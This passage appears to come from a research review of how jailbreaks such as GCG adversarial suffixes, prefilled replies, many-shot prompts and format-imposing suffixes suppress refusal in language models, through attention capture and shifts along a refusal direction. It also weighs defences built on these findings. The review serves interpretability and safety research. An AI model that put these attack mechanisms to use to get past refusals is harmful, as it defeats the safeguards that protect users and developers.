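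Kwon then tested whether the prefill continues to suppress refusals through attention. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, he blocked attention to the prefilled words from roughly the first nine tokens the model generated after them. Refusals rose from 3 to 24 per cent. As a control, he blocked the same total amount of attention to other tokens in the prompt, and refusals stayed at 1 per cent.

The control is informative because any knockout also redistributes the blocked attention among the other tokens. That disturbance alone might interrupt a harmful reply and trigger a refusal, whichever tokens were blocked, but the control shows that it doesn't. Blocking an equal number of tokens would be a poorer comparison, because attention sinks receive far more attention than the prefill does. Matching the amount of attention blocked is harder for suffixes, because if a suffix receives 70 per cent of a head's attention,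 only 30 per cent is left to block elsewhere.

Blocking attention to the prefill later in the reply had almost no effect, and 24 per cent is far from a full recovery, so early attention is only part of the explanation. Refusals also didn't clearly return in a 7-billion-parameter chat model, where the prefill attack was weaker to begin with.

A further experiment used the base model, the version of Qwen2.5-1.5B without safety training, which has no trained refusal for an attack to defeat. Blocking its early attention to the prefill still reduced harmful content from 64 to 25 per cent of replies, while the matched control left it at 64 per cent. This suggests, as Kwon concludes, that a prefill works mainly because language models continue the text in front of them. Safety training adds a smaller effect, since the chat model shifts more of the freed probability to refusal words.

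Prefilling the start of a response can also stop a model from refusing while it still strongly represents the request as harmful, mostly because the model continues the text it is given. Finding the same combination with a suffix is therefore weaker evidence that the suffix targets refusal specifically. GCG optimises suffixes to produce an affirmative opening, so a suffix could work partly by making the prompt look like text that such an opening would follow.

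### Can the model still use the information?

In all of these readings, the probe may be finding information that the model no longer uses. A vector with thousands of entries holds many traces of the prompt, and a classifier needs only one that separates harmful from harmless examples. *Representation Engineering* itself warns that such readings show only a correlation, and recommends changing the activation and observing the effect.

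The trace may also reflect something other than harm. Kwon checked his probe on XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The harmless questions scored 0.21 on average and the unsafe ones scored 0.49, so the probe responds to more than vocabulary. But requests from its own training collection scored about 0.97, so it also depends heavily on how a request is phrased.

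Interventions provide better evidence that harm information can still affect the reply during an attack. In *Representation Engineering*, the team amplified Vicuna's own reading with the rule

x′ = x + sign(v · x) v

where v is the harmfulness direction. The rule adds v if the projection is positive and subtracts it if the projection is negative. Under the GCG attack, refusals of harmful requests rose from 16 to 83 per cent, while compliance with harmless ones fell only from 98 to 92 per cent. This looks like proof that the model's own reading was still correct, since a wrong sign would push a harmful request further from refusal. However, simply adding v to every prompt worked almost as well, with 81 per cent refusals and the same 92 per cent compliance. The experiment therefore shows that the path from harm to refusal can still work under attack, but not that the information already present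 was travelling along it.

Kwon's prefill experiments had similar results. Adding the harm direction at the reply's tokens restored refusal in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for random directions of the same size. With a weaker prefill, the model still refused 41 of 70 requests, and the probe's score helped predict which ones. The harm information therefore still seems to have had some influence with this prefill, though the sample is small and the prediction was only moderately accurate.

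For suffixes, the objection applies more to the claim that the model "knows" a request is harmful than to the attention account. If a suffix stops the template tokens from copying the refusal signal, information about harm should remain readable earlier in the prompt and have little effect on the reply. Researchers could test how much of that information the model can still use by asking Zhao and colleagues' question about harm for a request with an effective suffix attached. They would need to swap the two answers, so that "No" meant harmful, because GCG favours affirmative openings and a suffix might produce "Certainly" whether or not the model had registered the harm.

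## Does the suffix target refusal or disturb the model more widely?

Much of the model's information about harm seems to survive an adversarial suffix, whereas a suffix that simply scrambled the activations would destroy it along with the refusal signal. A general breakdown is therefore unlikely, but the suffix may still affect more than refusal. Attacks vary in how many token positions, attention heads, residual-stream directions and behaviors they affect, and an attack that is narrow in one respect can be broad in another. For example, a suffix could draw the attention of only eight heads and through them change the reply's language and tone as well as whether the model refuses.

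| | If the suffix targets refusal | If the suffix disturbs the model broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Token positions | It acts through the few positions where the model settles on refusing | It acts through every position after the request, including those of the reply |
| Attention heads | Mainly the heads that carry the refusal signal turn away from the request | Most heads turn away from the request |
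| Directions | The stream changes mostly along the refusal direction | The stream changes in many directions, and refusal is one of them |
| Behaviors | The model stops refusing but otherwise answers as before | Answers to harmless questions also change or get worse |

Token positions are the least informative of the four, because the causal mask confines the disturbance to positions after the request whether it is broad or targeted, and a knockout would stop either kind. The evidence on heads is mixed, since an attack seems to change a few heads a lot and many others somewhat. The two explanations differ more clearly in their predictions about directions and behaviors.

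### Why the search could produce either

GCG scores a suffix only by how probable it makes an affirmative opening. Suppose that moving the residual stream at the last template token one unit against the refusal direction raises the log-odds of that opening by 1. One suffix moves the stream 5 units against the refusal direction and changes nothing else. A second does the same but also moves the stream 20 units in directions that don't affect the opening. A third doesn't move the stream along the refusal direction, but moves it 50 units in another direction that raises the log-odds by 0.1 per unit. All three suffixes raise the log-odds by 5, so GCG scores them the same.

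The search might still tend to find the refusal direction, because a small change along it has a large effect on the reply. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) added vectors of length 1 to the residual stream and ranked the refusal direction against 99 random ones by how far each moved the model from refusal towards compliance. Refusal directions taken from the last few layers ranked near the top.

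The random vectors are a weak baseline, however, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector has almost no component along any particular direction that affects the model's behavior. Directions from the last layers may also mainly promote or block certain opening words, so Arditi and colleagues excluded those layers when they selected a refusal direction.

Side effects are hard to avoid because GCG can only swap whole tokens, and each swap changes thousands of numbers in the residual stream at once. The objective penalizes a side effect only if it makes the target phrase less likely. That phrase usually restates the request, as in "Sure, here is a phishing email", so the search favors suffixes that leave the topic readable. The objective includes no similar pressure to preserve the model's arithmetic or usual writing style.

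Suffixes often work on requests they were not optimised for. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimised each suffix for a single request, yet most worked on at least 2 per cent of all the requests tested.

### The direction of the shift

Yu and colleagues measured which way attacks move the residual stream in Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They applied four attacks to 400 harmful requests. One was GCG, two others (PAIR and AutoDAN) also generate attack prompts automatically, and the fourth was a fixed set of templates written by people. For each attack, they kept the requests on which it succeeded and computed at every layer

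shift = mean of x over attacked prompts − mean of x over the same prompts without the attack

They then took the cosine similarity between this shift and −r, the reverse of the refusal direction. They calculated r as the difference in means between 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions.

For GCG and the other three attacks, the shifts aligned with −r far better than chance in all three models, at all but the earliest layers. Yu and colleagues plot the cosines but don't list the values for GCG. They conclude that adversarial attacks all work by removing the refusal direction from the model's activations.

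The cosine between the shift and the refusal direction can be far above chance even when most of the shift lies in other directions. Two random directions in a space with d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, which is about 0.02 for a stream with 2,048 entries. A cosine of 0.5 is more than twenty times that. But squaring the cosine gives the share of the shift's squared length that lies along the refusal direction, which is only 25 per cent in this case. If the shift has length 10, the stream moves 5 units against refusal and about 8.7 units perpendicular to it (5² + 8.7² ≈ 10²). The cosine would have to be about 0.71 for half of the squared length to lie along the refusal direction.

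Averaging over many requests can also make an attack look more focused than it is. Suppose an attack moves the residual stream 5 units against refusal on every request, plus 20 units in a direction that varies randomly between requests. On a single request, the cosine is 5/√(5² + 20²) ≈ 0.24. Averaged over 100 requests, the random parts shrink to about 2 units, so the cosine of the mean shift is 5/√(5² + 2²) ≈ 0.93. The mean shift shows what the attacks have in common, which can be a small part of the shift on any one request.

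Yu and colleagues also plotted the shifts in two dimensions, where the shifts look nearly parallel to the change from harmful to harmless instructions. They chose those dimensions to capture the variation among these instructions, so the plot mostly hides anything else that an attack changes.

### What to compare the shift with

Random vectors are a poor baseline because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The difference between almost any two sets of prompts tends to lie along the same few directions, so two such differences can have a cosine well above 0.02 for reasons unrelated to attacks. Yu and colleagues partly allow for this by computing their baseline direction from real activations, as the difference between the means of two random halves of the pooled harmful and harmless instructions.

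The baseline does not account for the effect of adding text. Any suffix takes some attention from the request, so even a random one probably moves the residual stream slightly against refusal. If random suffixes produced a cosine of 0.3, a cosine of 0.5 for GCG would be much weaker evidence that GCG targets refusal. The length of the shift would matter too. A random suffix with a shift of length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 would remove 0.6 units of refusal, while a GCG suffix with a shift of length 12 and a cosine of 0.5 would remove 6. Comparing the length and direction of the shifts from both kinds of suffix would show how much of the effect comes from the optimisation.

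*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) uses an even stricter baseline, failed GCG suffixes. It plots the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction across the layers of four models. The three most successful suffixes lowered the similarity a great deal, while the three least successful lowered it only marginally. The drop that Arditi and colleagues saw with one suffix in Qwen 1.8B is therefore not peculiar to that suffix or model, and it isn't a side effect of every GCG suffix.

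### Restoring the refusal component

A model that is about to comply probably resembles a model answering a harmless request, however the attack worked. Since Yu and colleagues kept only successful attacks, some alignment with −r could be a result of compliance instead of its cause. To test this, they ran the model on successful attack prompts and reset the projection onto the refusal direction to its average for the same requests without an attack. All four attacks then succeeded far less often.

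The reset returned the refusal component to its usual level for a harmful request but did not change the part of the shift perpendicular to the refusal direction. The attacks' remaining changes were mostly not enough on their own to make the models comply.

But adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so the reset might also have stopped attacks that worked some other way. Yu and colleagues report that the reset barely affected general ability. Llama-3 8B's score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, fell only from 7.24 to 7.07, for example, and it would probably have fallen further if the model had begun to refuse everything. However, it isn't entirely clear which intervention produced these scores, because the paper's text describes restoring the refusal component while its table labels the rows with the abbreviation for removing it.

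Training experiments also suggest that GCG suffixes mainly target refusal. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from their activations about half the time. GCG's success rate fell from 63.5 to 16.6 per cent in Mistral, from 61.4 to 11.6 per cent in Gemma and from 27.1 to 13.3 per cent in Llama-3. Training on the same data without removing the direction left the rates at 57.5, 54.7 and 28.3 per cent. If GCG mostly worked through unrelated changes, training the models to refuse without this direction should have helped much less.

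### When the signal stays but the vector grows

A broad disturbance could also weaken refusal without removing any of the refusal signal. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 20 and a projection of 10 onto the refusal direction, for a cosine of 0.5. If a suffix adds enough in other directions to increase the length to 100, the projection stays at 10 but the cosine falls to 0.1.

Normalisation would make later layers respond to the difference. If the model rescales the next block's input to a length of 20, that block receives 10 units of refusal without the suffix and 2 units with it. The stream still contains all 10 units with the suffix, but each later block receives a weakened version while the vector remains that long.

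Rescaling would weaken every other signal in the stream by the same factor of five, including the topic of the request. Successful attacks still produce relevant answers, which might not happen if the topic signal were that much weaker. Arditi also reported that a suffix lowered the projection onto the refusal direction, which rescaling alone can't explain. Growth of the vector may still add to the effect, and measuring both the stream's length and its projection for successful and failed suffixes would show by how much.

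### Which part of the shift predicts success?

Ball and colleagues separated movement along the refusal direction from movement in all other directions. For each request and suffix they computed

push = projection without suffix − projection with suffix

orthogonal shift = length of the change at right angles to the refusal direction

If a suffix moves the stream from (10, 0) to (4, 8), and the refusal direction is again (1, 0), the push is 6 and the orthogonal shift is 8.

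For each model, they generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried each suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't optimised for, giving 990,000 pairs of request and suffix. They then used logistic regression to predict which pairs would succeed, allowing for differences in how often individual requests and suffixes succeed. The coefficients in the table give the change in the log-odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation.

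| Predictor | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, on its own | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift, on its own | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Push, in a joint model | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, in a joint model | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

On its own, a larger orthogonal shift is associated with more success in every model. When the regression also includes the push and the request's own alignment with refusal, the coefficient for the orthogonal shift is much smaller in three models and negative in two. In Llama-2, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplies the odds of success by about 37 (e^3.61), while the same increase in the orthogonal shift multiplies them by about 0.76. The coefficient probably drops because suffixes with a strong push also tend to cause a large orthogonal shift, so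 most of the shift's apparent benefit comes from the push.

This is good evidence that the refusal direction matters more to a suffix's success than a typical direction does, but it doesn't show that the suffix causes little movement in other directions. A suffix could move the residual stream 5 units against the refusal direction and 20 units in other directions, and the smaller movement might still predict success better because the reply depends so heavily on the refusal direction.

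The orthogonal shift also measures only distance, so it lumps together all directions other than the refusal direction. If half the suffixes moved the stream in a useful direction and half moved it the same distance in a useless one, the useful direction could decide which attacks succeed, but the size of the shift would not predict which ones. Ball and colleagues report that favoring either movement along the refusal direction or movement orthogonal to it during the search made suffixes for Llama-3.2 somewhat more successful, although success was rare in every version. Orthogonal movement may therefore help in some cases.

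The predictors in the joint model account for only 19 per cent of the variation in success for Llama-3.2, compared with 50 to 69 per cent for the other three language models. Much of what makes a suffix work on Llama-3.2 must therefore be something these measurements don't capture.

The push also helps predict which suffixes transfer to another model. For suffixes that Ball and colleagues optimised on Llama-3.2 and tried on Qwen, the coefficients were 1.34 for the push and 0.53 for the orthogonal shift. Hardly any suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama-3.2, and neither quantity had a statistically significant effect there.

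*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) studied transfer with 33 attacks and 20 models. Attacks transferred better between models that represent harmless prompts in similar ways. Making models more similar by training them on harmless data alone also increased transfer. Attacks therefore seem to depend partly on how a model represents ordinary text. An attack could still target refusal, because the refusal direction presumably builds on those ordinary representations.

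### Other directions that change

A suffix could target refusal even if its effect doesn't lie along a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions and showed that a modified GCG search can produce suffixes that strongly reduce one of them and make the model comply. Under Ball and colleagues' measure, part of that reduction would count as orthogonal shift, even though it acts on refusal.

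Evidence is mixed on how much different jailbreaks share a mechanism. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found that different types of jailbreak shift a model's activations in similar directions. Subtracting one type's shift also made other types less successful, so the similarity appears to affect the model's behavior. But the shifts reduced the representation of harm less clearly in one model, and the researchers caution that suppressing this representation may not be the only way jailbreaks work.

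*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports less overlap. Classifiers trained on a model's activations could predict whether an attack would succeed, but the features they relied on were specific to the type of attack and the model, and were not simple directions. Using the non-linear classifiers to guide changes to the activations also changed how often attacks succeeded, more effectively than linear methods did. This suggests that the classifiers were not just picking up traces of an attack's style that have no influence on the reply.

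These results concern many types of jailbreak. For suffixes specifically, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to compare the features that different suffixes activate most strongly. The suffixes activate many of the same features, with more overlap within a family of models than between families. This suggests that the suffixes do not disturb the model arbitrarily. But the comparison includes only each suffix's strongest features, so it would yield a small set even if the suffix changed many others. Some of the shared features may also be active only because all the suffixes are unreadable strings.

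*From Stories to Features* reports that pushing the model back along the safety-related directions that suffixes had shifted reduced harmful answers without making it refuse more harmless requests. A general push towards refusal would probably have increased refusals of harmless requests too, so some of these directions may carry information about the attack that the usual refusal direction lacks.

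### How the same suffixes affect harmless tasks

Models under a successful attack usually give coherent, relevant answers, but this is limited evidence against general damage because an attack must produce such an answer to count as successful. Studies of successful attacks therefore leave out the cases with the most damage, such as suffixes that make the model produce gibberish.

Harmless tasks are a better test. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) took the strongest GCG suffix they had found for each model and added it to every question in six multiple-choice tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

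| Test | Llama-2 7B | With suffix | Llama-3 8B | With suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 76.0 | 74.0 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 45.1 | 40.7 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.9 | 57.2 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 69.1 | 69.6 | 73.4 | 72.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.7 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 40.9 | 38.4 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

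Llama-3 lost 0.9 points on average, and Llama-2 lost 4.4, mostly because of a large drop on ARC-Easy. Najmuldeen and Mousavi also took answers from three intermediate layers of Llama-2, using a different suffix for each, and ARC-Easy scores fell by 13 to 20 points every time, so the drop isn't specific to one suffix. They conclude that GCG suffixes are targeted and don't degrade the model's general representations.

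The scores support the weaker claim that the suffixes leave most of the model's knowledge usable. Multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of a few fixed answers, so a disturbance that affects them all equally doesn't change the score. Najmuldeen and Mousavi didn't test a random suffix, which might have caused some of the same losses. They also describe the models as both pretrained and safety-aligned. If they used versions without safety training, the suffixes had little refusal to overcome, and the results may not apply to chat models.

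Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested answers that a model writes out in full. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, either through the system prompt or through fine-tuning, and then used jailbreaks to get answers. This allowed them to check whether the answers were correct, which is difficult for harmful requests. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

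tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

The second accuracy covers only questions the model answered. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 per cent of the school mathematics problems it was given, so a tax of 10 per cent would reduce its accuracy to 84.5 per cent.

The drop in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92 per cent, and was largest for attacks that use another model to rewrite the prompt. On the mathematics problems, GCG succeeded about as often as TAP, one of these rewriting attacks, but their drops in accuracy were vastly different. TAP's was large, so GCG's was presumably much smaller. An attack can therefore get past a refusal without seriously damaging the model's reasoning. However, the refusals in these tests were taught by a system prompt or short fine-tuning and may work differently from those taught by ordinary safety training, so the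 result is only indirect evidence about GCG attacks on harmful requests.

### Suffixes that add a response format

A suffix might also overcome refusal by adding something that competes with it, such as a strong tendency to answer in a particular format. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, tested this with suffixes derived entirely from harmless examples. One suffix makes a model answer in verse and another in numbered points. In Llama-2 7B, each suffix imposed its format on almost 90 per cent of harmless prompts. The model complied with 68 per cent of harmful requests when given the numbered-points suffix, but with none when given the verse suffix. Mistral 7B, whose safety training is weaker, complied with most harmful requests when given either suffix.

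In Llama-2, a strong format is therefore not enough to prevent refusal, and the kind of format the suffix imposes also matters. This is plausibly because an answer in numbered points opens with "1" and so cannot open with "I cannot", whereas a model can refuse in verse.

Suffixes derived from harmful examples sometimes also changed the format of the model's answers, although nobody had asked for this. One made the model repeat itself and another made it write its answer as a computer program. Each did so on more than half of harmless prompts and got harmful answers about 90 per cent of the time. GCG can apparently produce similar effects. Some GCG attacks that still worked after Yu and colleagues' training made the model reply in Italian or in slang. The instructions used to find the refusal direction contained little of either, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the model is less likely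 to refuse in such unfamiliar contexts.

Zhao, Li and colleagues also measured how much a suffix changes the model's final hidden state, the vector it uses to predict the next word. They correlated the vector for a request with a suffix with the vector for the request alone, and then with the vector for the suffix alone.

In one example, when the suffix was a string of exclamation marks, the final state had a correlation of 0.99 with the request's state and 0.01 with the suffix's. With GCG suffixes, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.73, so the final state resembled the suffix's state more than the request's. Removing one direction would rarely change the state this much. Even if the refusal direction accounted for a quarter of the vector's squared length, removing it would lower the correlation with the request only to about 0.87.

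But the final hidden state determines the next word, so it must change a lot whenever a response begins with "Sure" instead of "I cannot". We would learn more about how the attack works from the same comparison in the middle layers. It would also help to compare the shifts that a suffix causes on harmful and harmless requests. If they were nearly identical, the suffix would mainly be adding content of its own. If the shift were large only on harmful requests, the suffix would mainly be interfering with refusal.

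| Narrow in | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Token positions | Nearly all GCG attacks fail when the template tokens can't attend to the suffix | Strong, but the causal mask would confine a broad disturbance in much the same way |
| Attention heads | Pushing eight heads against refusal is enough in smaller Llama models, but attacks change many heads to some degree | Moderate that a few heads matter most, weak that only a few change |
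| Directions | Movement against refusal predicts success better than movement elsewhere, and restoring the refusal component stops most attacks | Strong that the refusal direction matters, weak that the change is confined to it |
| Behaviors | Most scores on harmless multiple-choice tests fall only slightly, but some suffixes impose a format or language | Moderate against general damage, weak that only refusal changes |

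## Does the account hold for other attacks and other models?

Most of the evidence on captured attention comes from GCG suffixes on a few small open models. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) looked for the same effect in three quite different attacks on Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma2 9B. The attacks were GCG; AutoDAN, which writes readable text around the request; and many-shot jailbreaking, which precedes the request with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions.

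### Attention slipping

For each head, Hu and colleagues added up the attention weights that the last token of the prompt gives to the harmful request, and computed

attention rate = attention to the request under attack / attention to the request on its own

A rate of 0.3 means that the head gives the request 30 per cent of the attention it would give without the attack. The fall in this rate is called attention slipping.

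For GCG, Hu and colleagues used 100 harmful requests and 60-token suffixes, and compared the attention rates at the start and end of the search. In Gemma2 9B, the median rate fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The starting string is as long as the final one, so extra text alone seems to account for the drop from 1 to 0.8, and the optimisation for the rest. Attention also fell in the other three models, though they plot those results without listing the values.

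The median covers every head in every layer, so attention to the request fell by at least 70 per cent in roughly half the heads in Gemma2 9B. Arditi and colleagues had studied only heads that write the refusal signal. A drop this widespread must include many heads that have little to do with refusal, which suggests that the attack captures attention broadly.

But the rate exaggerates some of these losses. It is the same for a head whose attention to the request falls from 0.80 to 0.24 as for one whose attention falls from 0.010 to 0.003, even though the second head barely attended to the request to begin with. The rate also leaves out the size of the vectors that a head copies, which the dominance score includes.

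To study all three attacks in the same way, Hu and colleagues took finished prompts and replaced all, half, a quarter, an eighth or none of the attack text with a placeholder letter. The more of the text they left intact, the more often the attack succeeded and the lower the attention rate was. The placeholders matter for many-shot jailbreaking because eight long conversations would draw attention away from a short request whatever they contained.

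Many-shot jailbreaking also puts its text before the request, so it can change any refusal signal at the request's own tokens. Attention to the request falls, as it does with a suffix, but this drop may explain less of the attack's success.

### Does attention fall before the model complies?

Hu and colleagues measured attention at the last token of the prompt, so attention to the request falls before the first word of the reply. But their rates include late layers, where the model's answer may already be determined. The fall might therefore result from the model being about to comply, rather than cause it to comply.

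Their other comparisons don't show which change comes first either, because attention and attack success change together during the search and when the placeholders are removed. The restored text may also affect the model in other ways. Hu and colleagues neither blocked attention nor measured the refusal direction. Their results show that falling attention accompanies compliance in more attacks and models than previously shown, but not that it causes compliance.

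Ben-Tov and colleagues offer better evidence on the order, at least for GCG. In an example from Gemma2 2B, which has 26 layers, the request's contribution to the last template token began to fade after layer 7, long before the final layers, and the suffix became dominant after layer 15. Their failed attacks also showed that strong capture doesn't depend on compliance. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the correlation between dominance and universality was 0.62 across 100 suffixes, slightly higher than in Gemma2.

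### Sharpening attention

Hu and colleagues also designed a defence, attention sharpening, which divides the scores of the prompt's tokens by a temperature T below 1 while the model generates its reply:

new weight(i, j) = A · exp(score(i, j)/T) / Σ exp(score(i, k)/T), summed over the prompt's tokens k

A is the total attention that the prompt received before the change, so the defence only redistributes attention within the prompt. If two tokens split this attention 60 to 40, a temperature of 0.5 makes the split about 69 to 31, and a temperature of 0.2 makes it about 88 to 12.

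They tested the defence only on prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR that had already succeeded, so the success rate without a defence was 100 per cent. To check whether the defence made the model's ordinary answers worse, they gave it 805 harmless instructions and counted how often GPT-4 preferred its answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Attack success with sharpening (%) | Answers preferred, no defence (%) | Answers preferred, with sharpening (%) |
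|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53 | 79.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 47 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Gemma2 9B | 28 | 87.1 | 84.4 |

With sharpening, about half the attacks still worked on average, and answer quality fell by 2.4 points. Lower temperatures stopped more attacks but did more damage to ordinary answers. Token Highlighter, an earlier defence that shrinks the embeddings of suspicious tokens, did slightly better on both measures, letting 48 per cent of attacks through and lowering quality by 0.2 points. SmoothLLM, which runs the model on 20 randomly altered copies of the prompt, cut attack success to 29 per cent but lowered answer quality by 17 points. Sharpening, however, needs no extra computing time or memory.

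Hu and colleagues then ran GCG against models that already had the defence. The average success rate was 42 per cent without sharpening and 23 per cent with sharpening at a temperature of 0.2. Most of the benefit came from the weaker models: Qwen2.5's rate fell from 63 to 11 per cent, while Llama-3.1's fell only from 11 to 9. Part of the improvement may come from sharpening making the search harder. At a low temperature, an attention head puts nearly all its attention on a few tokens, and small changes in the scores barely affect the weights. The gradients that guide GCG carry less information, so the search may miss suffixes that would work.

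The defence is also a poor test of whether lost attention causes compliance, because it favours whichever tokens have the highest scores. It can return a head's attention to the request or give the suffix even more of it, depending on where those tokens are. Hu and colleagues expect the attack to fail either way, since a model that pays too little attention to the request can't give a relevant harmful answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues stopped many attacks with nearly the opposite change, by damping the contributions with the largest attention weights. Researchers would have to measure the refusal projection with the defence on to find out whether sharpening restores refusal or only makes the answer irrelevant.

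### Attacks that work without strong capture

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with others, including handcrafted instructions to begin by agreeing and to cooperate. The handcrafted suffixes had lower dominance than the GCG suffixes, although they still describe the handcrafted ones as strong hijackers. The comparison doesn't separate handcrafted suffixes that worked from those that failed, so it is only weak evidence that an attack can succeed with lower dominance.

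Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens* that appended end-of-sequence tokens draw much less attention than GCG tokens but still weaken refusal. Their attention comparison covers only one head in Llama-2 7B, so other heads might attend to these tokens more.

Tokens that receive little attention could still have a large effect if they write strongly against refusal. For example, a head might normally write 4 units along the refusal direction. If added tokens take a fifth of its attention, that falls to 3.2 units when the tokens are neutral, but to 1.0 when they write −11 units per unit of attention. A small change in an early layer could also grow as later components respond to it.

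Prefilled replies avoid the prompt's final tokens altogether, so Kwon's models complied without any loss of attention there. The refusal signal doesn't always fall before the reply begins, either. *HARC* (2026) measures separate directions for harmfulness and refusal while a model reads the prompt, and finds a different pattern for each of three attacks:

| Attack | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
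| DAN (a role-play prompt) | Intact | Suppressed |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the prompt) | Negative | Activated |
| CodeAttack (the request becomes a coding task) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The result for PAIR seems to contradict Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who found that PAIR also shifts the residual stream against refusal. But they used a single difference-of-means direction, which probably mixes harm with refusal. A prompt that the model represents as harmless would move the stream against that combined direction even if a purer refusal signal rose. In successful DAN and PAIR attacks, a strong refusal signal also appeared during the reply, but according to *HARC* it came too late to stop the model from complying.

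### Refusal in models without attention

State-space models are an even harder case for the attention account, because they have no attention heads to capture. They carry information from token to token in a running state, which they update roughly as

new state = exp(ΔA) · old state + contribution of the current token

A is negative and fixed by training, and Δ depends on the token. A larger Δ erases more of the old state and writes in more of the current token.

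In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found a refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has no attention layers. They also mapped a transformer's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba and removed it there, which made the model answer harmful requests. Removing a random direction had a far smaller effect. The refusal direction therefore doesn't depend on attention.

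Optimised suffixes got harmful answers from Falcon-Mamba on 15 per cent of prompts without the researchers' defence and on 1 per cent with it. The model might answer some of these requests without a suffix, so a rate as low as 15 per cent needs to be compared with the rate for the requests alone. If suffixes do cause the failures, they must do so without capturing attention, because Falcon-Mamba has no attention layers.

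In a recurrent model, suffix tokens might instead overwrite the request. If each of 20 suffix tokens keeps 95 per cent of the old state, 36 per cent of the request's trace remains in the state. If each keeps 85 per cent, only 4 per cent remains. This would resemble dilution in a transformer, but it is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by comparing how much of the request remains after successful and failed suffixes.

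A suffix in a transformer needs some attention to have any effect, but jailbreaks in general do not appear to need the unusually strong attention capture seen with GCG. There is better evidence that GCG usually defeats refusal this way than that every attack must.

### Which models and attacks the evidence covers

Researchers have tested the parts of the account on different models and attacks. The table lists the main tests.

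| Claim | Study | Models | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal signal falls | Arditi and colleagues | Qwen 1.8B | One GCG suffix |
| | Ball, Hasrati and colleagues | Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 3B, Llama-2 7B, Vicuna 13B | GCG |
| | Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama-3 8B | GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, human-written templates |
| Attention shifts | Arditi and colleagues | Qwen 1.8B, eight heads | One GCG suffix |
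| | Ben-Tov and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B, Gemma2 2B | GCG |
| | Hu and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma2 9B | GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot |
| Blocking attention stops the attack | Ben-Tov and colleagues | Gemma2 2B | GCG |
| | Kwon | Qwen2.5 1.5B, partial recovery | Prefilled replies |
| A few heads matter most | *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* | Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B | GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, many-shot |
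| | Huang and colleagues | Llama-2 under attack, three other Llama and Qwen models without | Several, including a GCG variant |

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* also reports a link between captured attention and a weaker refusal signal across several models and suffix methods.

Of the suffix experiments, the knockout covers the fewest models, a single one with 2 billion parameters. Ben-Tov and colleagues' damping experiment supports the same conclusion in two other models, but less directly. Only two models in the table, Vicuna 13B and Llama-3 70B, have more than 10 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues showed that erasing the refusal direction suppresses refusal in models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the direction exists in larger models too. The tests in the table don't show whether suffixes weaken it in those models by capturing attention.

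A few heads also appear to matter in another kind of attack. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) studies a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. In Llama-2 7B, most heads had little effect on the output distribution, while a small group in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27 had a large one. Yin and colleagues found suppressed heads much earlier, in layers 0 to 3, so different attacks may involve different heads. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that selects and rescales a sparse set of heads, covers GCG and other attacks on five models, including Llama-3.1 and Gemma-3. Such a defence can show that adjusting a few heads is enough to restore refusal, but not that attacks change only those heads.

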